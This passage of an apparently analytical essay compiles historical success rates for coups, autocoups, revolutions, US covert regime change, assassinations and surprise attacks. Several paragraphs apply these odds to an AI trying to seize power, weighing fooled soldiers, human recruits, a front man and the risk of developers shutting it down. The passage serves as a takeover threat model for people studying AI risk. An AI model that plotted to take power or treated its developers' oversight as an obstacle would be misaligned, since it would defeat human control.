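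*Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts what it calls autocoups, in which a leader stays in office beyond the original limit by extra-constitutional means. It lists 83 between 1945 and 2023, in 63 countries, of which 64 (77.1 percent) succeeded. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 68 to 86 percent. In Africa, 28 of 36 autocoups succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups there, so the difference isn't due to comparing stable regions with unstable ones.

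The two lists include different events because their definitions differ. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree, which fits Goldsmith's definition. The autocoup definition doesn't cover these acts, because Fujimori didn't extend his time in office until the next year, when a new constitution allowed his re-election. For the same reason, the autocoup dataset excludes 229 of the 279 events on an older list of incumbent takeovers. It also includes a case that few people would call seizing power, in which Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil gained the right to stand for a second term, won it, and left when it ended.

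Success rates also differ greatly by method. Changing the rules to permit re-election is the most common method, with 26 successes in 37 attempts. All ten leaders who abolished term limits succeeded, as did all eight who delayed or cancelled elections. Leaders who refused to accept defeat at the polls did worst. The dataset's table lists three such cases, all failures, while the accompanying text gives one success in four. The text also describes President Sukarno's 1963 bid to rule Indonesia for life as a failure, although all seven leader-for-life cases in the table are successes. Because of these discrepancies, the rates for single methods are unreliable.

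A sitting leader has an advantage in seizing power because he controls state money and has influence over courts, legislators and the security services. He can also win over one group at a time and present each step as lawful, so opponents never face a single moment when they must act. A president who tries to seize power all at once gives up that last advantage, as South Korea's president did in December 2024.

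Failure is also less damaging for a sitting leader. The dataset has a separate category for leaders who failed and still completed their original term. Carlos Menem of Argentina won a constitutional change and a second term, then asked the courts to allow a third. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, and he served out his term. The dataset records a leader's repeated attempts as notes on a single case, so the success rate per try, which is the relevant rate for a one-shot attempt, may be lower than 77 percent.

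### Forces that watch each other

Rulers know that soldiers are the main threat to them, and many organize their armed forces to prevent coups, which scholars call coup-proofing. According to Hale, the usual methods in the Middle East include paying the army well, splitting it into parts that distrust each other, and building up paramilitary forces to balance the regular ones. Syria had eight coups between 1949 and 1970, the year Hafez al-Assad took power. He and then his son ruled until December 2024, when rebels rather than officers overthrew the regime.

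On Singh's account, a rival force makes it harder to create the impression that everyone has already joined. A colonel may guess what other colonels will do, but a presidential guard with its own commander, pay and weapons has reasons to fight for the president that the army lacks. A guard also protects the president in person. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews, 2025) uses data on what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017, and finds that capturing the leader is significantly associated with success. It also suggests that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who already has a presidential guard. Strong plots are more likely both to catch the president and to win, so capture may contribute less than the correlation suggests. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had isolated Gorbachev, but this helped them little while Yeltsin was free to speak.

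Rival forces don't remove the danger of a coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated coup-proofing prevents coups in quick succession and gives rulers more time, but their risk of eventually falling to a coup stays high however long they last. So a low number of coup attempts in a well-guarded state doesn't mean that its officers have become loyal.

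### Benin, December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on Benin's state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. They had attacked his residence and seized senior officers. This was close to the method Singh describes, a surprise move followed by a public claim that everything was over.

But the claim was false, and enough people could see that. The presidential guard had held the residence and Talon was free. His government asked Nigeria for help, and Nigeria sent fighter jets and then ground troops to drive the plotters out of the television station and a military camp where they had regrouped. France supplied surveillance and logistical support, and West African states agreed to send a regional force. By evening Talon was on television and Tigri had escaped.

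It isn't clear how much the foreign troops changed the result, since the plotters had already failed to capture the president, but they did remove any chance that the plotters would recover. Beninese officers who were waiting to see which side would win could now expect it to be the government, because Nigeria's air force was acting regardless of what they decided. Tigri had authority over only some soldiers in Benin, but Talon could call on a neighbouring air force because he was still the recognised president.

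### What a post provides

Position alone predicts outcomes fairly well. In the figures of Albrecht and colleagues, predicting success for every insider and failure for every outsider would have been correct for 349 of 477 attempts, or 73 percent, compared with 52 percent for predicting failure every time. Good planning, luck and the strength of the government's defences may help explain the other 128 outcomes.

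Neither Singh's rank groups nor the insider label measures how well the plotters planned. Senior officers may be better planners, since they have longer careers and can wait for a good moment. But foresight is unlikely to explain most of a 47-point gap between officers of the same armies, many of whom had similar training. The methods that work for insiders also depend on their posts. A Ghanaian captain could have seen the possibilities in Acheampong's letter as clearly as the general did, but he would have had no power to call the meetings. When a coup comes down the chain of command, as in Turkey in 1980, mid-ranking officers only have to follow orders.

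The longer lists don't show a lasting rise in the success rate of coups. Hale takes a rising rate among recent coups as a sign that plotters have learned from experience and plan more carefully. But outsiders led 36 of the 54 attempts after 2000, a larger share than in the data as a whole. If plotters have become more skilful, the improvement has been too small to show in the totals.

Skill matters more in Singh's account than in the raw rates, because the contest is over beliefs, and a clever planner might create a false impression of support without holding any rank. In July 1944 the German conspirators created such an impression for a few hours by assuring officers that the whole army had joined them. Many officers acted on it until the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In 2016, Turkish plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an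 aide's phone. Such a bluff has to hold up when people with real authority contradict it, and modern communications make it hard to silence them all.

The outsiders' 29 percent is therefore a better starting point than one half for a planner who holds no post, and it is probably still too high. The outsiders in these data were soldiers, with weapons, men under their command and friends in other units. An AI with a good general's foresight would have a general's odds only if soldiers also obeyed it as they obey a general. For that, people would need to have given it that authority beforehand or to have been fooled into thinking that someone had.

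## Revolutions and armed rebellions

Rebels and protesters start from a weaker position than even a junior officer, because they hold no post in the state they want to overthrow. Since 1900, armed campaigns against a state have succeeded about a quarter of the time and unarmed ones about half the time. Both rates have fallen since 2010. These rates are for whole campaigns, which can last for years, so they don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

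### The NAVCO count

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan claimed that unarmed campaigns between 1900 and 2006 were more than twice as effective as armed ones. Their data became the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) project. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) combined a later version with a second dataset and counted 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019, 303 armed and 325 unarmed.

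All the campaigns had what Chenoweth calls maximalist aims, which means removing the national leadership, seceding, or driving out an occupier or colonial power. Campaigns for women's rights or better environmental laws don't count. The unarmed campaigns relied overwhelmingly on methods such as strikes and demonstrations, although about 40 percent of them also had a violent fringe.

A campaign counts as a success if it brings down the government or wins independence within a year of its peak, and the compilers judge that it caused this result. A campaign that wins only concessions counts as a limited success. By 2019, 565 of the campaigns had ended.

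| Outcome | Unarmed campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

The two groups are of similar size, so roughly 40 percent of all finished campaigns succeeded. About three-quarters of the armed campaigns, which were rebellions and insurgencies, ended without the rebels getting what they fought for. Even the 26 percent that succeeded include wars of secession and independence, in which the rebels only had to make a government leave, not take it over.

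NAVCO's definition of success sets no minimum time in power, whereas the coup lists require a week or a month. Egyptians forced out Hosni Mubarak in February 2011, and the army removed his elected successor in July 2013. Clarke's *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution* uses data on counterrevolutions from 1900 to 2015 and finds that opponents are less likely to reverse violent revolutions than nonviolent ones. Clarke attributes this to the strong and loyal armies of the regimes that violent revolutions produce. The 51 percent success rate of unarmed campaigns therefore counts victories that are more likely to be reversed than those of armed campaigns.

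### The fall since 2010

From the 1960s until about 2010, the success rate of unarmed campaigns stayed above 40 percent, reaching 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 percent. The success rate of armed campaigns has been falling since the 1970s, and only 8 percent have succeeded since 2010. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay 2022) dates the decline in unarmed campaigns' success from 2001.

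The figures for the last decade were partly provisional. Fifteen unarmed campaigns began in 2019, and some had peaked less than a year before Chenoweth's article appeared in July 2020. The 8 percent success rate for armed campaigns probably rests on few cases, because such campaigns have become rarer. It also predates two large rebel victories, the Taliban's in Afghanistan in 2021 and the one in Syria in December 2024, and including them could raise the rate noticeably. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an extension of NAVCO to 2021 but gives no release date.

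The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated. That is a lower success rate than NAVCO's for unarmed campaigns, but both figures can be right because NAVCO also includes separatist campaigns.

Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, and the United States may be less willing to restrain its allies, but Chenoweth thinks changes in the movements themselves explain more of the fall. The average unarmed campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent since 2010. More than half of recent campaigns have had violent fringes, up from about a third. Organisers who gather crowds through social media often skip the slow work of building a coalition that can strike, negotiate and keep going.

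The political scientist Mark Beissinger argues in an interview with Laczó, published as *Mark R. Beissinger* (2022), that regimes have learned to push protests away from the centres of government and to repress them harder. Crowds have responded with more rioting.

A selection effect could also lower the success rate. Chenoweth counts 96 new unarmed campaigns between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the decade before. If phones and social media let people launch campaigns that earlier organisers would have judged hopeless, the rate would fall even if governments were as vulnerable as before. The number of successes may not have fallen, since 40 percent of 60 is 24 and a third of 96 is 32. Coup attempts, by contrast, have become much rarer, while their success rate has held steady.

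### City and countryside

Beissinger compiled a list of 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014. He defines a revolution as a mass siege of a government by its own population that aims to change the regime and bring about substantive political or social change. He is mainly interested in where revolutions happen, because cities are dangerous for both sides. They contain both the highest concentration of the state's soldiers and police and the ministries, broadcasters and palaces that a revolution has to capture. He calls this the proximity dilemma.

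Nineteenth-century revolutionaries mostly tried armed insurrection in the capital. As armies gained firepower in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, these insurrections came to succeed very rarely, according to Beissinger. From the 1920s, revolutionaries moved to the countryside, as the Chinese Communists did after terrible losses in the southern cities. Revolutionaries were safer in rural areas but couldn't threaten the government directly, and Beissinger notes in *Location and Rebellion* that rural revolutions last substantially longer than urban ones.

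Revolutions returned to the cities late in the twentieth century. The share of urban episodes that were unarmed rose from a quarter before 1985 to three-quarters since. The most common kind is now what Beissinger calls the urban civic revolution, in which organisers try to bring as many people as possible into a central square. He says these succeed at an extraordinarily high rate compared with other revolutions, though the success rate for revolutions in general has dropped in recent years.

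Protesters in city squares agree on little beyond getting rid of the ruler. Beissinger's surveys from Ukraine, Tunisia and Egypt show that participants held more diverse political views than supporters who stayed at home. The new government depends on this coalition and inherits the old state almost intact, so it tends to be unstable and to change less. Although this kind of revolution succeeds most often, it gives the winners the least control over what happens next.

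### The missing failures

As with coups, failures are easier to miss than successes, especially when an unarmed campaign fails early. A violent rebellion attracts reporters even if it loses, but a peaceful movement that the police break up in its second week may leave no trace in English-language sources. The title of *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) refers to this problem of studying the cases that are easiest to find.

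Dworschak reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 South American campaigns missing from the first version of the NAVCO dataset. Eleven were unarmed, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied that first versions of datasets commonly miss some cases, but that Lehoucq may have used different inclusion criteria.

The effect on the success rate depends on how many more campaigns are missing. If about 290 of NAVCO's 325 unarmed campaigns had ended, a rate of 51 percent means about 148 successes. Adding Lehoucq's 11 cases would lower the rate by less than one percentage point. If six other regions had the same omissions, the rate would be about 46 percent. The rate would fall to 30 percent only if the list were missing about 200 failures. Later versions of NAVCO may already include some of Lehoucq's cases, so the correction could be smaller.

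Most of the published dispute is about whether unarmed methods work better than armed ones, a question that is more sensitive to missing cases. Dworschak reran the eight regressions in Chenoweth and Stephan's book, which try to separate the effect of unarmed methods from other influences on the outcome. In three of them, the effect by itself was not statistically significant. He then took the fullest model that still showed an effect, which covered 134 campaigns, and added invented failures modelled on real unarmed campaigns that the original analysis had dropped for lack of data. Adding just one failure usually made the effect insignificant at the 10 percent level.

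The original estimate was 0.96 with a standard error of 0.53, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it already missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. A single failure among 134 cases hardly changes the success rate of unarmed campaigns. Dworschak says his results don't show that civil resistance fails or that violence works better.

Chenoweth and Stephan had anticipated the problem and tested for it by treating half of the armed campaigns as failed unarmed ones. Armed campaigns still did not have a higher success rate. Dworschak objects that this compares raw success rates and ignores other differences between the two groups. That is a fair criticism of a causal claim, but it matters less for a base rate, which requires only the raw numbers.

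The argument has continued this year. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, say that the book misreported some results in ways that made the data look more favourable to civil resistance. Chenoweth's list of publications includes a working paper with Stephan, dated 26 August 2026, that describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong" in its title.

*Codebook for Revolutions Dataset* (Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Semichev, 2024) describes a separate list, built at HSE University in Moscow to avoid these gaps. It covers 228 episodes in 103 countries between 2000 and 2024. Each episode must involve at least 1,000 participants and a real effort to overthrow the government by non-institutional means. The Russian protests against electoral fraud in 2011 and 2012 drew up to 100,000 people in Moscow but don't meet the second requirement, because the protesters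 gathered in a square they had agreed on with the authorities and the movement paused so that activists could take their summer holidays. The dataset keeps such borderline cases under a separate label, so users can calculate rates with or without them.

A later presentation by the same team, *New Opportunities for Analyzing Revolutions* (2025), says that NAVCO includes "mostly successful events". Taken literally, this is wrong, since about 60 percent of NAVCO's finished campaigns didn't fully succeed. There is better evidence for Dworschak's narrower point that unarmed failures are more likely to go unrecorded than unarmed successes.

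None of these lists would include forty people who storm a radio station and surrender by nightfall. The group is too small for the Moscow list, and one evening is too short to count as a campaign. Failed one-shot attempts from outside the state usually look like this, so undercounting is a bigger problem for estimating one-shot success than for the dispute about unarmed methods.

### Why revolutions surprise their leaders

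Revolutions, unlike coups, often have no planned date. Lenin was in Zurich in February 1917 and learned of the revolution in Russia largely after it had happened. Chenoweth points out that many regimes look immovable until a movement topples them, as Omar al-Bashir's did in Sudan in 2019, and that observers then say the regimes had been weak all along.

The economist Timur Kuran explains this by arguing that people living under a repressive government hide their real views. Each person needs a certain number of others to protest before joining feels safe or worthwhile. Nobody can observe these thresholds, and people may not know their own until they reach it.

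In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, everyone privately wants the government gone. A hundred of them will protest whatever happens. Another 400 will join once they see 150 people in the street, 1,500 more once they see 500, and the remaining 8,000 once they see 2,000. On an ordinary day, the 100 protest alone and go home. Then the police beat a student, and 50 of the 400 become angry enough to protest regardless. The crowd is now 150, which brings out the other 350, then the 1,500, and then everybody else.

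The beating changed only 50 people's minds, but the crowd grew from 100 to 10,000. If the 400 had been waiting for 1,000 others, the crowd would have stopped at 150. The town would have looked the same the day before in either case, and the organisers couldn't have told the difference, however good their judgement, because they didn't know how many others people were waiting for.

Beissinger considers this an extreme view. Revolutions, he told Laczó, "actually occur where we would expect them to occur". In recent decades, most have occurred in lower-middle and middle-income countries with corrupt, repressive governments and long-serving leaders. He also rejects the opposite view that revolutions, like earthquakes, must come once enough pressure has built up. Many countries have had the right conditions and plenty of possible triggers without a revolution.

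He compares revolutions to hurricanes, which form in known regions, though few of the small storms there develop into one. By his figures, one tropical disturbance in eight becomes a depression, one depression in ten becomes a tropical storm, and 60 percent of tropical storms become hurricanes, so fewer than one disturbance in a hundred becomes a hurricane. A forecaster could therefore identify the countries where a revolution is likely without being able to tell which protest will grow into one.

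Kuran and Beissinger disagree about how much is predictable, but on either view a planner would find it very hard to choose the right day. Protest movements can cope with this because a small failed protest often does them little harm, and they can soon hold another. A planner with a single attempt has to guess the thresholds correctly the first time. Access to private messages might help, since part of the problem is missing information, but it wouldn't show how people will react to events that haven't happened yet.

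### Planned insurrections and spontaneous uprisings

The People Power revolution in the Philippines took four days and Ukraine's Orange Revolution about 17, but most revolutions take much longer. The 228 episodes on the Moscow list cover 789 episode-years, so the average episode was active in about three and a half calendar years. The Taliban fought for two decades after losing power in 2001.

If an armed campaign could launch three major offensives, each with the same independent chance of winning, an overall success rate of 26 percent would imply about a 10 percent chance per offensive. This is only a rough illustration, because real rebels learn from defeats and lose fighters. The success rate also looks low in the yearly version of NAVCO. In *Selection from the NAVCO dataset v. 2.0*, a published extract, about 7 percent of the entries are coded as successes, and about four-fifths of the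 entries describe mainly armed campaigning.

An insurrection is a planned attempt to seize power by force on a date its leaders chose. In an uprising, the crowd gathers before anyone has a plan for taking power, or grows far beyond what the organisers expected. NAVCO separates campaigns by their weapons, not by how planned they were, so neither column of the table measures how often insurrections succeed.

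The 51 percent success rate for unarmed campaigns is the wrong rate for a one-shot attempt, because these campaigns win by drawing in huge numbers of people, and larger crowds make soldiers and officials more likely to desert the government. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* examines 36 unarmed revolts that changed a regime after 1945 and finds that protest could usually bring about the change only if the military permitted it. Sometimes soldiers overthrow the government themselves. In January 2000, a two-day uprising in Ecuador ended in what the Moscow researchers call a "coupvolution", a revolution that pro-revolutionary officers complete with a coup. An AI with no mass movement behind it could not count on such crowds or on help from officers.

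Planning seems to help. Chenoweth finds that movements which organise, train and build coalitions before taking to the streets attract larger and more diverse followings. The fall of Augusto Pinochet in Chile and of communist rule in Poland followed years of such work. These planners built organisations that could survive setbacks, and they didn't need to predict the decisive day.

The 26 percent success rate for armed campaigns is a closer match, but it is probably too high for a single attempt because it includes campaigns that lost many battles before they won. It is slightly below the 29 percent for coups by officers outside the ruling circle, who usually had only one try but already commanded soldiers. The best match is the armed insurrection in a capital city. Beissinger judges that such insurrections very rarely worked in the age of modern armies, which suggests a chance well below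 one in four. An attacker who could disable the army's communications or weapons might do better, since the state's firepower usually defeated those insurgents.

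## Covert operations and assassinations aimed at foreign governments

Intelligence agencies have far more money and training than insurgents and can usually try again after a failure, but like insurgents, they hold no post in the state they attack. During the Cold War, US covert campaigns brought the side Washington backed to power 39 percent of the time. About one in five attempts to assassinate a national leader succeeded.

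### Washington's secret campaigns

For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched US archives for every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She calls an attempt covert if the US government did not publicly acknowledge its role, and overt if it openly used military force. She counted a case only if at least three primary documents confirmed it, which ruled out some coups often blamed on the CIA, such as the 1967 coup in Greece. American officials may have known the plotters or expected that coup, but she found no sign that they helped to plan it.

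Her table lists 66 covert campaigns. Planners called off two of them, against Syria in the 1950s and Grenada in 1979, before carrying them out, which leaves her total of 64 attempts. The US-backed side came to power in 25 of those (39 percent).

The United States also made six overt attempts, and four succeeded. O'Rourke takes the higher overt rate as evidence that secrecy lowers the chance of success, because a secret operation has to stay small. That is plausible, but six cases are too few to establish it. If overt attempts had the same 39 percent chance as covert ones, at least four of six would still succeed about one time in six.

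The 39 percent success rate overstates the odds of a single attempt succeeding, because O'Rourke counts whole campaigns against a country rather than single operations. The United States encouraged three coups in quick succession against the Guatemalan government in 1954, and she records them as part of one successful campaign. Most of the campaigns lasted several years.

She also includes four campaigns, two in Italy and one each in France and Japan, in which the United States helped a ruling party keep winning elections. She counts all four as successes, although no ruling party lost power. Without them, the success rate falls to 21 of 60, or 35 percent.

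Unlike coup lists, which tend to miss failures, a list of secret operations might miss successes, because the best-kept secrets never reach an archive. O'Rourke thinks this is a small problem. In the 1970s the CIA's director ordered officials to report anything potentially incriminating, and the resulting file, declassified in 2007, contains no regime-change case that she had missed. She names three suspected cases that she could not confirm, involving elections in the Philippines and Greece in the 1950s and a coup in Iraq in the early 1960s. Counting all three as successes would raise the success rate only to 42 percent.

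### What the money could buy

The success rate depended heavily on the method.

| Method | Campaigns that used it | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Backing a coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The rows add up to more than 64 because some campaigns used several methods.

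The election results are the weakest evidence of American skill, because several of the winning parties were already ahead in the polls. The United States probably made more difference in Chile in 1964, when it paid over half the campaign costs of the winning presidential candidate, Eduardo Frei.

Nine of the 13 US-backed coups succeeded. That 69 percent success rate is close to the 76 percent for officers inside the ruling circle and far above the 29 percent for officers outside it. With so few cases the standard error is about 13 percentage points, but the gap with the outsiders is much larger than that. A foreign agency can't order a battalion to move, so it needs a local partner who can. When it found one, its odds were similar to the partner's. Six of the seven coups against democracies succeeded, compared with three of the six against authoritarian governments.

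US support for armed dissidents succeeded much less often than armed campaigns in general, about a quarter of which succeed. The United States usually turned to this method where it had no allies inside the government, and the groups it supported were weak. Some were trying to break away from the Soviet Union itself. Afghanistan, one of the four successes, cost more than $6.6 billion in the 1980s.

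American campaigns against Soviet allies succeeded 10 percent of the time, those against nonaligned states 43 percent, and those against America's own allies 70 percent. In an allied country, American agents could travel freely and meet politicians without attracting the security services' attention. American strength relative to the target doesn't explain the pattern well. In Western Hemisphere operations, the US military was on average 217 times the size of the target's, yet attempts in Haiti, Suriname and Cuba still failed.

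### Recruits and exposure

Each person who joins a secret operation might be an informer. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these campaigns, estimated that an anti-Soviet resistance cell of ten people had a 50 percent chance of having been penetrated by the security forces. If each member carried the same independent risk, that risk was about 7 percent. A cell of three would then face a 19 percent risk and a network of 30 almost 88 percent. Assuming independence is crude, because one informer often leads the police to others, but the calculation shows why an operation big enough to overthrow a strong government rarely stays secret.

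In more than 70 percent of the campaigns, someone publicly accused the United States of interfering while the attempt was under way. These accusations weren't proof, because the CIA attracted many false ones too. In 1971 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told Henry Kissinger that people thought of the agency whenever anything happened in the world. Exposing the sponsor also doesn't necessarily stop the operation, because the target government can't arrest the CIA the way police arrest domestic coup plotters.

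An AI's plot might be harder to infiltrate than a resistance cell if copies of the AI did most of the work, but every human it recruited would still pose this risk. The AI also could not count on being as safe as a sponsoring government, because its developers could shut it down or retrain it.

### Why Washington kept trying

In a review for *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Ryan Grauer points out that the United States began 15 covert campaigns in 1949 and 1950 to support dissidents against the Soviet Union and other communist states. Thirteen had failed by 1956. Three more, begun between 1958 and 1961, also failed. No campaign of this kind succeeded until the last years of the Cold War.

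O'Rourke argues that secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but greatly lowers the expected burden, so officials thought operations were worth trying even when they would probably fail. Another reviewer, Jenna Jordan, finds this unsatisfying because it is unclear why anyone would accept even a small burden for poor odds. Grauer suspects that presidents may simply have wanted to be seen, or at least to see themselves, as doing something about communism.

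Within ten years of a failed campaign, the chance of a military dispute between the United States and the target was 50 percent, compared with about 5 percent for countries the United States had not targeted. Some of that gap reflects existing hostility, but it persisted when O'Rourke compared the targets with similar countries. The officials who planned these operations mostly kept their jobs, while officers who lead failed coups risk execution.

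That difference lowers the success rate, because planners who lose little by failing will make many attempts with poor odds. The same professionals might have done better than 39 percent if they had been allowed only one attempt and had waited for a good opening. On the other hand, campaigns contain several tries, which raises the success rate, and the data don't show which bias is larger. For the argument about AI, the more worrying lesson is that poor odds did not deter a planner who expected to lose little by failing.

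It is also debatable whether these were the best human planners. Kissinger told Zhou he was vastly overestimating "the competence of the CIA". *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, attributes part of the persistent failure to how government agencies planned operations together. A single AI might avoid some of those coordination problems, but the dissidents in Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe also had no army, and better coordination in Washington would not have changed that.

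### Attempts on leaders' lives

Killing a leader requires far less cooperation than replacing a government. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) counts 298 publicly reported attempts to assassinate national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59, or 20 percent, killed the leader. The rate is 24 percent among the 251 attempts in which the attacker actually used a weapon. The list includes all kinds of attackers, most of whom had far fewer resources than an intelligence agency, and omits plots that never became public.

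O'Rourke's zero successes in three cases are consistent with a 20 percent success rate, since at that rate three failures in a row would happen about half the time. But her three cases included more than three plots, because American officials backed several against Fidel Castro alone.

Jones and Olken argue that once an attack is under way, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there, and he would probably have died if he had spoken for as long as usual. To check whether such cases are typical, Jones and Olken compared successful and failed attempts and found that the countries and leaders involved were broadly similar beforehand. The type of weapon affected the odds, so they adjusted for it.

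Calling the outcome close to random means that conditions in the country before the attack did little to predict which attempts would succeed, not that success and failure were equally likely.

The effect of a leader's death is very hard to measure because countries where assassins kill leaders tend to be unstable already. Comparing them with peaceful countries would make earlier troubles look like effects of the killing. Countries where an assassin tried and failed make a much better comparison because they also had people willing to attack. If luck determines which attempts succeed, later differences between the two groups are probably due to the leader's death.

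A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow the country's rules, and the effects were still visible ten years on. Killing democratic leaders produced no comparable change. Assassinations also affected wars, mostly by intensifying small conflicts that had already begun.

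Failed attempts could account for part of the 13-point gap, if autocrats who survive an attack tighten their control. Even with a 13-point increase, most autocracies remain autocracies.

The near-randomness of assassination outcomes is discouraging for a planner, but it doesn't prove that foresight is useless. Jones and Olken tested whether a country's circumstances predicted the outcome, not whether careful assassins did better than careless ones. Coup outcomes are much less random, since knowing whether the leaders were insiders is enough to predict about three-quarters of them correctly.

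### After the leader has gone

A successful assassination removes one person but gives the attacker no more say over the successor. Jones and Olken's 20 percent success rate for assassinations therefore can't be used as the chance of seizing a state.

O'Rourke's standard for success is higher, because the US-backed side has to take power. But about half the governments that the United States installed covertly later fell to assassination, revolution, war or another coup, so the installed government avoided a violent end in only 12 or 13 of the 64 campaigns, about 20 percent. The covert campaign in Lebanon counts as a success because US-backed candidates won the 1957 parliamentary elections, even though the United States had to send troops the next year to keep them in power.

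Installed leaders often disappoint their sponsors as well. The new government usually faced the same pressures that had made the old one resist Washington. Leaders who followed American wishes looked like puppets and lost support at home, while those who followed domestic opinion came into conflict with Washington. According to O'Rourke, only leaders who still depended heavily on American aid were willing to keep acting as Washington's agents.

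Alexander Downes reaches a similar conclusion in *Catastrophic Success* (2021), a study of foreign-imposed regime changes over the past two centuries. He finds that they make civil war and the violent removal of the new leader more likely, and don't reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening and target states. One reason he gives is that the new leader has to satisfy both the foreign power and the people at home. Another is that the defeated army sometimes falls apart, and thousands of men go home with their weapons and start an insurgency. Denison (2020), in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, describes a growing scholarly consensus that regime-change operations often fail and have harmful side effects.

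Two overt American operations this year show that removing a leader is different from controlling a state. In late 2025, Downes and O'Rourke warned in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that an attempt to overthrow President Nicolás Maduro would not end well. They thought threats and airstrikes were unlikely to make him leave, and that covert methods usually fail. Maduro stayed until American special forces broke into his compound and seized him on 3 January 2026, as Engelsberg Ideas' *Trump's bid for hemispheric supremacy* recounts. Power passed to his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, whom The American Conservative's *Trump Risks It All on Regime Change Abroad* describes as more cooperative with Washington. The United States got a more compliant government by leaving most of the old one in place, under the threat of further force.

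On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iranian state media confirmed his death the next morning (WTOP News, *Trump talks regime change in Iran after strikes*, 2026). More than four months later, *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) counted the war among the failures of regime change in the Middle East because the Islamic Republic was still standing. It had a line of succession and armed forces whose commanders had strong reasons to keep fighting.

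Insiders who win a coup can govern more easily because the army and ministries already take orders from people like them. An outside planner has to find such people and keep them loyal once they have their own army and treasury. An AI that governed through a human front man would also have to keep him loyal. To avoid relying on him, the AI would need its own means of policing and supplying a country from the start, which is far more than any of O'Rourke's 25 successes required.

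## Surprise attacks in battle and in war

People who hold no post in a state can still attack it before it is ready. In the best-known set of battles, attackers who achieved surprise met or exceeded their aims 69 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those who didn't. These figures are for single battles, though, and several attackers who won the first battle by surprise went on to lose the war.

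### Whaley's battles

The figures come from a list of 168 military operations in the historian Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969). Later researchers have reused the list, which covers 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. All but two of the operations had at least 5,000 attackers. Sixty-eight are strategic operations, which opened a war, campaign or major battle and involved surprise, deception or both. Another 47 are what Whaley calls tactical operations, which were more local and also involved surprise or deception. The remaining 53 had neither and serve as a comparison.

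He counted an attack as a surprise if the defender misjudged whether it would come, or when, where, in what strength or by what method. He counted any attempt to trick the defender as deception, even if nobody fell for it. In 10 of the 84 operations that used deception, the defender was ready anyway, and 30 attackers achieved surprise without deception.

Whaley then compared each outcome with the attacking commander's goals. The table groups the operations by how many of the five things the defender got wrong.

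| Things the defender misjudged | Operations | Well above expectations | About as intended | Well below expectations | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 35 |
| One or two | 58 | 11 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Three to five | 50 | 17 | 20 | 12 | 1 |

Attackers lost 59 percent of the battles in which they had no surprise and 9 percent of those in which they had some.

Casualties followed the same pattern. On average, defenders lost 14.5 soldiers for each one the attacker lost when they were surprised, and 1.7 when they weren't. A few mass surrenders inflate the first number. When Whaley dropped the most extreme 5 percent of cases at each end, the averages fell to 5.3 and 1.1.

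Even the trimmed averages probably exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because Whaley averaged the casualty ratios of individual battles. Suppose the defender loses nine men for each man the attacker loses in one battle, and the attacker loses nine for each man the defender loses in the next. The two sides have done equally well, but the average of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6 in the attacker's favour.

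### Weak points in the comparison

Whaley's set of strategic operations is nearly complete, since he looked for every case in the standard histories of these wars. His tactical and comparison operations are only a selection. A later reanalysis for the CIA's Deception Research Program made the same distinction between a near-complete set of major battles and a convenience sample of small engagements. The trimmed casualty ratio is higher for tactical surprises (6.2) than for strategic ones (4.5), which may be because historians remember small battles mainly when the result was spectacular.

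The comparison group has a similar problem. Six of its 53 battles are Italian offensives on the Isonzo river in the First World War, and three are Allied attacks at Monte Cassino in 1944. Each series is almost the same attack repeated against the same defences. But even if we count all nine as defeats and remove them, attackers without surprise lost 26 of 50 battles.

The mix of wars doesn't explain the gap either. Whaley gives separate figures for battles where he knew both sides' strength.

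| Period | Met or exceeded aims with surprise | Met or exceeded aims without surprise |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 17 of 25 (68%) | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| After the First World War | 46 of 67 (69%) | 5 of 34 (15%) |

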